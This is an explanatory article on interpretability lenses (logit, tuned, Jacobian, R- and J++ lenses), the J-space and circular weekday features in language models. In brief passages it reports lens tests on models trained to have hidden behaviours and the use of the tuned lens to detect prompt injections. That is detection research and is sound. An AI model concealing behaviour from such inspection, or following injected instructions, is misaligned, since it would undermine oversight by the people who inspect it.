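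Da Silva and colleagues followed true and false answers through the layers and found that both began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an early one revealed little about which answer was true. This result counts against DoLa's assumption more than against the lens, which may have tracked both answers correctly. But it shows that a method based on logit-lens readings from one model family may fail on another.

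The logit lens's results can depend as much on the choice of layer as on the choice of model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests the lens on 16-layer OLMo models trained to have hidden behaviours, and measures the probability it assigns to words related to each behaviour. At layer 7, that probability was indistinguishable from noise in all but one case, where it was still only about a tenth of its value at layers 14 and 15.

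### A trained correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for differences between layers. It changes the activation before applying the logit lens:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Each layer has its own matrix *A* and vector *b*, which together form an affine map that the paper calls a translator. The matrix can undo rotations and stretches. In the example with the turned activation, a matrix that multiplies the activation by −1 recovers (1, 0.5) and hence "spider". The vector accounts for what later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero.

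Training adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the lens's probabilities closer to the model's output. If *p*(*v*) is the model's final probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the lens's, the loss at one position is their KL divergence:

loss = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and training minimises its average over many texts. The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It does not use concept labels or correct answers, so if the model wrongly predicts that spiders have six legs, training pushes the lens towards "6" as well. Belrose and colleagues chose this loss so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything the model had not learned. The model's weights stay fixed. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and took less than an hour for all of a model's translators on a machine with eight graphics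 processors.

The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth of the Pythia models, showed much less bias towards particular tokens, and also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues tested whether it relied on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens's output and replaced the activation's value along each one with its average. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is better causal evidence than most probes have. But it concerns directions that affect the next token, and doesn't show that the lens's top-ranked words name the concepts the model is using at that layer.

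They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Changes in its predictions from layer to layer separated prompts with injections from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. The logit lens did worse on most tasks, but a standard outlier test on the activations of a single middle layer did about as well as the tuned lens overall.

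### Reading the answer too early

The loss causes a problem for reading intermediate concepts. In the example, the matrix that turned the activation back recovered "spider" with a probability of 72%. But the model's output is 95% "8", so this translator has a loss of 1.09. If we also set *b* to (−0.5, 1.5), the update that later layers add on this prompt, the lens outputs "8" and the loss falls to zero. Real translators have to work on many texts with different updates, but whenever the lens can predict the answer from an activation, training rewards it for outputting the answer instead of an intermediate concept like "spider".

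*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this happening in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", the tuned lens outputs "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears in some layers but ranks lower. The logit lens produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then shows both "Mars" and "red" in later layers. When the prompt asks for a line of poetry, the tuned lens outputs whitespace because a line break comes next.

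The paper suggests that the tuned lens predicts from early activations what kind of token will come next, then shows the most likely token of that kind. "Red" therefore doesn't establish that the model had computed the answer by layer 38, because the activations might only encode that the answer is a colour. Prompts about planets of other colours would help to distinguish the two explanations.

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's correction hardly depends on the text. The vectors that the two lenses assign to the same token have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 there, so the matrix *A* changes little. When Anthropic's researchers removed *b* from the tuned lens, its readings became almost identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's better predictions in these layers therefore come almost entirely from *b*. Because *b* is the same for every prompt, it can make the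 lens favour tokens that are common in general, but it can't add information about the particular text.

This complicates a finding by Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), who applied the tuned lens to four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They interpret these tokens as early guesses that the model makes with little context and then revises. To check that the lens wasn't the cause, they retrained it with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, which was still the top token very often. This makes it less likely that the result came from too many updates for that token. But training could still make the constant *b* favour common tokens because of the probability they receive at other positions,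 so the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. Removing *b* in these models too would test this directly.

The evidence for middle layers is stronger, because Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the model. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens ranked the letters A to D highest by about the middle of Pythia-6.9B. They then replaced activations in these runs with activations from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. The change occurred at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options highest. So the lens can show when a model narrows down its possible answers, which is close to what its training rewards.

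The trained correction may not help with image inputs. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the two lenses on language models connected to image encoders, reading the activations at positions that hold parts of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one of four model pairs and did worse than the logit lens in the other three.

Anthropic's researchers consider the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for inspecting a model's intermediate steps. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but they calculate each matrix from derivatives of the model instead of training it to match the output.

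## The Jacobian lens and how it is fitted

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the lens has a matrix that describes how much the final activation changes, on average, when an activation at that layer changes slightly.

### What a Jacobian measures

A derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes with its input. If raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the derivative is about 3. A function that turns one list of numbers into another has a derivative for each pair of input and output numbers. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives, with one row per output number and one column per input number.

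Suppose an activation halfway through a model has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the later layers turn it into the final activation (*x* + 3*y*, *xy*). On one text the activation is (2, 1), so the final activation is (5, 2). Raising *x* by 0.01 gives (5.01, 2.01), and raising *y* by 0.01 instead gives (5.03, 2.02). On another text the activation is (4, −1).

| Jacobian entry | First text | Second text | Average |
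|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of *x* on the first output number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of *y* on the first output number | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of *x* on the second output number | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect of *y* on the second output number | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The effects on the first number are the same everywhere because *x* + 3*y* is linear. The effects on the second number depend on the text. The effects of *x* on it cancel, although *x* affects it in both texts.

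The J-lens uses this kind of average. For layer *l*,

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation at layer *l* and position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the final activation at position *t*′. The average runs over all positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and many prompts. It includes later positions because attention can carry information forward.

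To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output step:

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

Replacing *J*ₗ with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens. Each row of *W*ᵤ*J*ₗ is the J-lens vector of one token. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector and the activation.

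In the earlier example with three words, one layer turned (1, 0.5) into (−1, −0.5) and the next turned it back. The second layer's Jacobian is −1 times the identity. The row for "spider" in the unembedding matrix is (2, 0), so its J-lens vector between the two layers is (−2, 0), and the dot product of that vector with (−1, −0.5) is 2. "Spider" gets a probability of 72% again. Later layers also added a fixed update of (−0.5, 1.5), which changed the answer to "8". Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens does not include this update, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

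A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with how the current text uses the concept. In the prompt about webs, a small push along the "spider" direction might raise the score of "8". In a text about a garden shed, the same push might raise the score of "spider", but there would be no reason to expect a change in "8". Anthropic's researchers average over many texts to keep the general tendency, so they interpret the top words as what the activation would typically make the model say, now or later.

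This interpretation requires some extrapolation, because a Jacobian describes small changes around one activation, while the lens multiplies an averaged Jacobian by the whole activation. If the later layers respond very differently to large and small changes, the top words may not match the activation's effect in that text.

### One row at a time

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also produces Jacobians. It starts from a single output number and works back through the layers to find the derivative of that number with respect to every number in every earlier activation. This gives one row of the Jacobian, so a model with 4,096 numbers per activation needs 4,096 such backward passes. The J-lens recipe is:

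1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and store the activations at all layers and positions.
2. Pick one of the 4,096 numbers in the final activation, add up its values over all positions, and backpropagate from the sum.
3. At each layer, average the resulting derivatives over positions. This gives one row of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other 4,095 numbers.
5. Do the same for 1,000 texts and average the matrices.

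Starting the backward pass from the sum in step 2 saves a lot of computation. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of a position and the same or a later one, and each pair has its own Jacobian. One backward pass collects a row from all of them. Pairs whose second position is earlier contribute nothing, because information can't flow back to earlier positions. Adding the effects instead of averaging them makes the matrix larger by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

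For a model of this width, fitting the lens on 1,000 texts takes about 4.1 million backward passes. The blog post *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* describes an implementation that handles eight output numbers at a time, which would reduce this to 512,000 larger passes. Each pass goes through all the layers, so one run produces the matrices for every layer. After that, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication.

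The J-lens therefore needs little text but a lot of computation per token. Its 1,000 texts contain 128,000 tokens, while the tuned lens was trained on about 65 million. Anthropic's researchers varied the number of texts from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A J-lens fitted on only 10 texts recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more texts improved it modestly.

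### Why a derivative differs from a regression

Both the tuned lens and the J-lens apply a matrix to the activation, so why would one output "8" and the other "spider"? A small invented model shows one possible reason. Let *s* be 1 when the text is about a spider and 0 otherwise, with half the texts of each kind. The later layers compute two scores from it:

score of "spider" = 0.2*s*

score of "8" = 1 if *s* is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

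The first formula represents a weak tendency to output the word "spider". The second represents a later layer that retrieves the number of legs once there is clear evidence of a spider.

| Word | Score at *s* = 0 | Score at *s* = 1 | Slope of the regression line | Derivative at *s* = 0 and at *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "spider" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "8" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A regression fits a line through the scores at 0 and 1. Between those points, the score of "8" rises five times as much as the score of "spider", so the regression translates *s* into "8". The derivative measures the effect of a slight change in *s* from 0 or from 1. Such a change leaves *s* on the same side of 0.5, so the score of "8" stays the same, but the score of "spider" changes. An average of derivatives therefore translates *s* into "spider".

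The difference depends on *s* never being close to 0.5. In a real model, a concept can be present to any degree, and the later layers respond along steep curves rather than steps. Suppose the score of "8" rises from 0 to 1 between *s* = 0.45 and *s* = 0.55, a slope of 10. If only 3% of texts fall in that range, the average derivative for "8" is 0.3, and the J-lens would also translate *s* into "8".

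The example also has only one feature, one position and one kind of question. A real average includes many texts that don't ask about legs, and these dilute the effect on "8" further. The tuned lens minimises the KL divergence from the model's output rather than squared error, though predicting the answer lowers that loss too. The example shows how a derivative can reveal an intermediate concept that a regression hides. Whether the later layers of real models mostly behave this way is an empirical question.

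### Six sets of known intermediate concepts

On the prompt about the fourth planet from the Sun, the tuned lens output "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In another test, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens and the logit lens both showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the preceding layers.

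Since such examples are easy to select, they also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that fits in a single token and appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The later blog post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* uses similar prompts and gives examples of five of the six kinds.

| Set | Example | Intermediate concept | Lead of the J-lens over the logit lens |
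|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | "Mars" | Modest |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers holding up their phones | "fame" | Modest |
| Other languages | A question in Spanish about the opposite of "grande" | "small" | Substantial |
| Misspellings | "resturant" | "restaurant" | Substantial |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | "dog", as a rhyme | Substantial |
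| Order of operations | A calculation with several steps | The result of an earlier step | Substantial |

The researchers chose one position in each prompt and counted a concept as recovered at *k* if it was among the lens's top *k* words at any layer. If "Mars" ranks fourth at its best layer, it counts as recovered at *k* = 5 but not at *k* = 3. They combined the results for many values of *k* into a score that is 1 when the right concept always ranks first.

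The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest of the three. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. The chosen position in those sets came just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show the concept.

Counting a success at any layer favours lenses whose words change from layer to layer, because they have many chances to include the concept, while a lens that outputs the answer at every layer has in effect one. The score also measures only how often a known concept appears somewhere in the lists, and a researcher who didn't know which word to look for would still have to pick it out. But the counting method can't explain why J-lens directions had larger effects than those of the other two lenses when the researchers removed or exchanged them.

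The order is almost reversed for predicting the next token. The tuned lens is best at every layer, as its training would suggest. The J-lens is worst through most of the network, with a larger KL divergence from the model's output than even the logit lens. Anthropic's researchers regard this as an advantage, because a lens that anticipates the output tends to hide the model's intermediate steps. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. That result alone doesn't show that the J-lens is worse at finding intermediate concepts, but poor prediction isn't evidence that it finds them either, since a broken lens would also predict badly.

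In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the three lenses gave meaningful words. The J-lens vectors there were nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses and occupied only a few dimensions. Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine similarity between J-lens and logit lens vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely had the same top word. These are the layers where the J-lens most often found concepts that the logit lens missed. In the last few layers, all three lenses agreed, as expected when little computation remains and the Jacobian is close to the identity matrix.

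### Choices in the recipe

The J-lens has no training objective, but its design still involves choices. Anthropic's researchers tested several of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The derivative can refer to the last layer's activation or the one before it. Including the last layer sometimes added meaningless words, perhaps because that layer mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. Their default lens for this model therefore stops one layer early.
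- A small change in an activation can alter which positions later layers attend to, as well as what they copy from those positions. One variant holds the attention pattern fixed and measures only the second effect.
- Another variant counts effects at the same position only, and another counts effects at later positions only.
- In place of the mean over prompts, one can take the median of each matrix entry, which very large values influence less.

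The different ways of fitting the lens gave fairly similar results. Taking the mean and stopping one layer early recovered concepts slightly better, and holding the attention pattern fixed could increase the effect of removing a direction. Leaving out the first few tokens of each text, or positions before punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

The J-lens still works when it counts only effects at the same position, which is the position the tuned lens also uses. Its ability to recover intermediate concepts therefore doesn't depend on including later positions. The difference between the two lenses must come mostly from something else, such as the J-lens measuring the effects of small changes rather than predicting the output.

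### When the average derivative equals the regression slope

The first of two mathematical accounts, published in August 2026, suggests that derivative and regression are closer than the example with *s* implies. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the function *f* that takes an activation to the average of the final activations at the same and later positions. The best linear prediction of *f*(*h*) from *h*, in terms of squared error, has the slope Cov(*f*(*h*), *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹. A theorem published by the statistician Charles Stein in 1981 implies that if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions, then

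average Jacobian of *f* = Cov(*f*(*h*), *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹

Under that condition, the J-lens matrix is exactly the regression matrix, whatever the shape of *f*.

We can check this by replacing the two values of *s* with a bell curve that has the same mean (0.5) and standard deviation (0.5), and replacing the step with a very steep ramp. Some texts then fall on the ramp however steep it is, and the average derivative for "8" is about 0.80, as is the regression slope. Both methods now translate *s* into "8". The derivative's advantage in the original example came entirely from the distribution of *s*, which had no values near the threshold.

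For other distributions, Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between the two matrices. The gap depends on how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian and how this departure varies with *f*. A second error arises because no matrix can reproduce a curved function exactly. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors shrank from the early layers towards the output. Yan and colleagues take this as support for their account and as an explanation for the poor readings in early layers.

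However, the shrinking errors are only weak evidence for the Gaussian assumption, because they could shrink without it. If the remaining layers were exactly linear, the average Jacobian would equal the regression slope for any distribution, and the function tends to be closer to linear when fewer layers remain. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, also object that transformer activations are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

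Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They measured the squared size of each pair's Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby position. Others involved positions that influenced many later ones or depended on many earlier ones.

They then built lenses from selected pairs only, using 200 texts, and tested them on the same six kinds of prompt. For next-token prediction, they counted the consecutive layers, ending with the last, at which the lens ranked the actual next token first. For intermediate concepts, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which the concept ranked in the top ten.

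| Pairs in the average | Next-token layers | Places showing the concept, all six sets | Places showing the concept, two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 | 16.35 |
| Largest 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 | 15.78 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 | 13.26 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 | 16.75 |

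Keeping only the largest 10–20% of pairs revealed the concept in more places on five of the six sets, with the largest gain on the multilingual prompts, but it didn't help on two-hop questions like the one about spiders. Results on two-hop questions were best without the same-position pairs, though only slightly, possibly because the intermediate concept matters mainly at a later position, where the model gives its answer. On average, removing the same-position pairs worsened results for both next-token prediction and intermediate concepts, which Yan and colleagues had hoped to separate by splitting the pairs. They describe the work as in progress.

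### Which directions survive averaging

An average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them, as the cancelled effect of *x* showed. In October 2026, Ostrow and colleagues therefore took a different approach and asked which directions still have a large effect after averaging.

Take a direction *v* of length 1, and push an activation slightly along it. Ostrow and colleagues describe the response of the final activations by three quantities:

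- Magnitude is the average size of the response over all texts and later positions.
- Lag coherence is the share of the response that remains after averaging over positions within each text. It is 1 if the response is the same at every position.
- Context coherence is the share that then remains after averaging over texts.

Multiplied together, they give the length of *Jv*, which is the strength of that direction in the lens:

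‖*Jv*‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Suppose we measure the effects of three directions on a single output number, in two texts and at two later positions in each.

| Direction | Effects in text A | Effects in text B | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the text | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Part of speech | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
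| A concept that text B reverses | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

The topic has the smallest effects on average but the greatest strength in the lens. Part of speech changes from word to word, so its effects partly cancel within each text. For the last row, Ostrow and colleagues give the example of declaring "opposite day" in a text, which changes how the model has to process everything else.

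The formula follows from the definitions and would hold for any model, but whether the lens finds directions that score well on each of the three quantities has to be tested. Ostrow and colleagues measured the leading directions of the J-lens matrix on new texts in four open language models. All three quantities were higher than for random directions and fell steadily from the strongest directions to the weaker ones. The quantities were much less ordered across directions found by three standard methods. However, the directions along which activations vary most did have large magnitudes, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens directions in magnitude after the first five.

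Ostrow and colleagues also trained a small two-layer transformer on artificial sequences produced by three hidden states that changed independently. They calculated in advance how strongly each state should appear in the lens. When the states differed only in how long they persisted, the lens directions matched them in the predicted order in every training run. When the states differed in how fast they rotated through their possible values, the order was also as predicted in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. Results for context coherence were noisier, and some directions corresponded to other properties of the input.

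This theory offers a reason why the J-space, as Anthropic's researchers call the activations that can be written as sums of a few J-lens vectors, accounts for at most 10% of the variance. Derivatives measure the effect of a change in the activation, regardless of how much the activation usually varies. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one with a variance of 100 and one with a variance of 1, and the output is twice the second number. The Jacobian is (0, 2), so the lens selects the second number, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. If the output were twice the first number, the lens would select that number, which accounts for about 99%.

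The theory is therefore consistent with a small share of variance but doesn't predict one. It also concerns the leading directions of the whole matrix, while a J-lens vector mixes these directions, weighting each by its strength and by how well its effect matches the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Ostrow and colleagues tested the open models at one layer each and on one dataset.

Because the lens favors stable effects, it can also miss information that changes quickly, such as grammar. To find such information, Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight the effects by a wave of a chosen frequency across positions, so that effects alternating at that frequency add up instead of cancelling. These lenses picked out the faster-changing hidden states in the small transformer.

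### The R-lens and the J++ lens

By November 2026, there were enough lenses that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) drew a family tree of them, including two that correct the J-lens.

The R-lens addresses the meaningless words in early layers. Perhaps those layers hold no concepts that the model could put into words. Or they do, but errors build up as backpropagation passes through dozens of layers, and the J-lens can't find them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests the second explanation with three changes to the backward pass, taken from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation:

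- The normalisation divides each activation by a number that depends on the activation. The R-lens treats this number as a constant.
- Inside the MLP, many models use the function *z* × sigmoid(*z*). The R-lens treats sigmoid(*z*) as a constant, so its slope is simply sigmoid(*z*). At *z* = −2, it uses 0.12, where the true slope is −0.09.
- Many MLPs also multiply two branches that both depend on the activation. If both rise by 1%, the product rises by about 2%, so ordinary derivatives count the input twice. The R-lens gives each branch half.

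The R-lens does not change the model's outputs, and it leaves attention and all purely linear steps as they are. But because it replaces some true slopes, its matrix no longer measures the exact effect of a small change.

The R-lens often showed concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it showed "Japan" at the position of "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens did so only at layer 14. For a question about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. Averaged over the test sets, the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models but did better on all the others. The gap grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

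The post concludes that early layers contain concepts that a lens can read. "Japan" at layer 2 is a modest example, since the word "sushi" may bring up Japan in any text. Better evidence comes from removing the R-lens directions in only the first half of the layers, which reduced most models' accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens directions did.

In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described the J++ lens as a further improvement. They found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so they cluster each layer's activations by similarity, compute an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these averages using learned weights. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's changes to the backward pass and removes words that show up spuriously. The result is still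 one matrix per layer.

In their tests, it revealed the concepts behind a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, although they present the work as preliminary. Learning the weights brings back some of the training that the J-lens avoided, so the readings again depend partly on the training objective. Removing spurious words makes the lists easier to read but doesn't improve the underlying directions.

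## What a concept subspace is

The J-lens assigns one direction to each token, but some concepts may need more than one direction. For instance, a model might use two numbers to track the day of the week. Researchers often use the word "subspace" for the activations that represent one such concept. They also use it for many concepts together, such as everything a lens can detect at one layer, although this can be a very different set of activations.

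In mathematics, a subspace is the span of some directions, meaning every point you can reach by adding them with any weights, positive or negative. The span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is a plane through the origin, and the sum of any two points in the plane is also in the plane. Interpretability researchers use "subspace" for at least three other things.

| Meaning | Activations it contains | Example |
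|---|---|---|
| Span of several directions | All weighted sums of the directions | The plane of gender and language |
| Multi-dimensional feature | The values of a single concept that needs two or more coordinates | Days of the week around a circle |
| Curved surface, or manifold | Points on a curve or surface inside a larger span | A model's running estimate of an average |
| Union of cones | Sums of a few vectors from a long list, with no negative weights | The J-space |

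Any set of directions has a span, so we learn nothing about the model from the existence of one. The claim that the weekdays form a circle within a certain plane, however, is about the model's activations and could be false.

### The J-space

Each layer has many more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and in most layers these vectors span the whole space of activations. Any activation in those layers, even random noise, can therefore be written as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors in infinitely many ways.

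*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* limits the number of vectors to get a meaningful set. The J-space consists of activations that are sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. Anthropic's researchers usually set *k* to 25 or less, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation.

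Suppose activations have two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. With *k* = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The activation (0.8, 0.6) has dot products of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96 with the three vectors, so the nearest point lies on the last ray:

0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.576, 0.768)

The activation's squared length is 1 and this component's is 0.92, so the component accounts for 92% of the total. The remainder, (0.224, −0.168), accounts for the other 8%.

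The J-space is not a subspace, despite its name. In this example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to it, but their sum, (1, 1), does not. Its weights also cannot be negative. The activation (−0.8, −0.6) has a negative dot product with all three vectors, so its J-space component is zero, whereas the span of (0.6, 0.8), which allows negative weights, would hold 92% of it. The formula in the paper's appendix uses spans, but the text and the method require non-negative weights. That restriction suits a list of the concepts present, because a negative weight would mean that the activation makes the model less likely to say the word.

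With *k* = 2, different sets of words can give the same component. For example, the activation (0.8, 0.6) equals both 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) and 0.35 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8). Each choice of *k* vectors defines a cone, which is the set of all their sums with non-negative weights. The J-space is the union of these cones. With 100,000 tokens and *k* = 25, there are about 6 × 10⁹⁹ cones.

No computer could check them all, so Anthropic's researchers use a step-by-step method called gradient pursuit. It picks the vector that best matches the activation, sets its weight, then repeats the process on what remains, adjusting the weights as it goes. In the example it would pick (0.6, 0.8) first and (1, 0) second. An early choice can be a poor one, so the result is an approximation. The result also differs from the list of top-scoring words. "Spider" and "spiders" may both score high because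 their vectors overlap, but once one is in the sum, the other adds little.

The appendix also defines a distance between two versions of the J-space, such as those from different lenses. This distance compares how much of each real activation the two versions fail to reproduce. Two lists of vectors can therefore define nearly the same space even if they have no vectors in common.

### How much of an activation the J-space holds

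A method that picks 25 vectors from a very long list will fit anything to some extent. The best 25 of 100,000 random directions would account for roughly 8% of a random activation with 4,096 numbers. Anthropic's researchers therefore counted how many J-lens vectors they could add before the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this count was near zero in the first third of the layers and then levelled off at a median of about 25.

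At that number, the J-lens vectors explained more variance than the random directions, but by at most 10% of the total. To get vectors for single concepts, the researchers asked the model to "Tell me about" each one, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of these vectors, with *k* = 16, typically accounted for only 6–7% of their variance.

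Many active vectors can stand for one category, so 25 active vectors don't amount to 25 separate ideas. In another test, the model read lists of 80 words, and a word counted as present if it was among the top 25 J-lens tokens in at least one middle or later layer, excluding the last few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any time, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. When a list changed from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

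To find out what makes up the other 90% or more, the researchers examined the features of sparse autoencoders. They counted a feature as part of the J-space if its direction gave high scores to only a few tokens, and they excluded features that merely predict the next token. The share that qualified peaked at about 15%. The features outside the J-space mostly tracked grammar and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the loop variable in a piece of code. The researchers note that autoencoder features may themselves mix content from inside and outside the J-space.

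Some of the unexplained variance may come from concepts that no single token names. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose short phrases whose vectors, added with non-negative weights, come as close as possible to a given activation. These phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, leaving more than two thirds unexplained. The 31% is not directly comparable with the 10%, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to give every direction equal variance, and they did not subtract a random baseline.

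### Days of the week

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of a concept that needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be parts that vary independently, and dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. If no such split exists, the feature is irreducible.

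Days of the week arranged on a circle are irreducible in this sense. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is 51.4 degrees further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them. The two coordinates also aren't independent, because the first determines the size of the second. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 along a single direction would distinguish them, but it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are neighbours.

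To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the results. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. They also scored 1,000 groups by how irreducible they were, and the three circles, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other features they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

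A circle can exist in a model's activations without helping the model answer questions. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Mistral 7B got 31 right. In Mistral and Llama 3 8B, researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

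These results change only part of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues still describe an activation as a sum:

*h* = *V*₁*f*₁ + *V*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f*ᵢ is now a short list of coordinates for one concept instead of a single strength. The matrix *V*ᵢ maps these coordinates into a plane or higher-dimensional subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the subspaces of other concepts. An ordinary concept direction is the case with one coordinate. The weekday circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, and a linear probe with two outputs can read it.

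Engels and colleagues saw hints that the circle also contains times between the days, since "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven days and moved the activation round it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states.

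They also reproduced the shifts for times of day, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size along a direction from "early" to "late", outside the weekday plane, changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but along a different direction.

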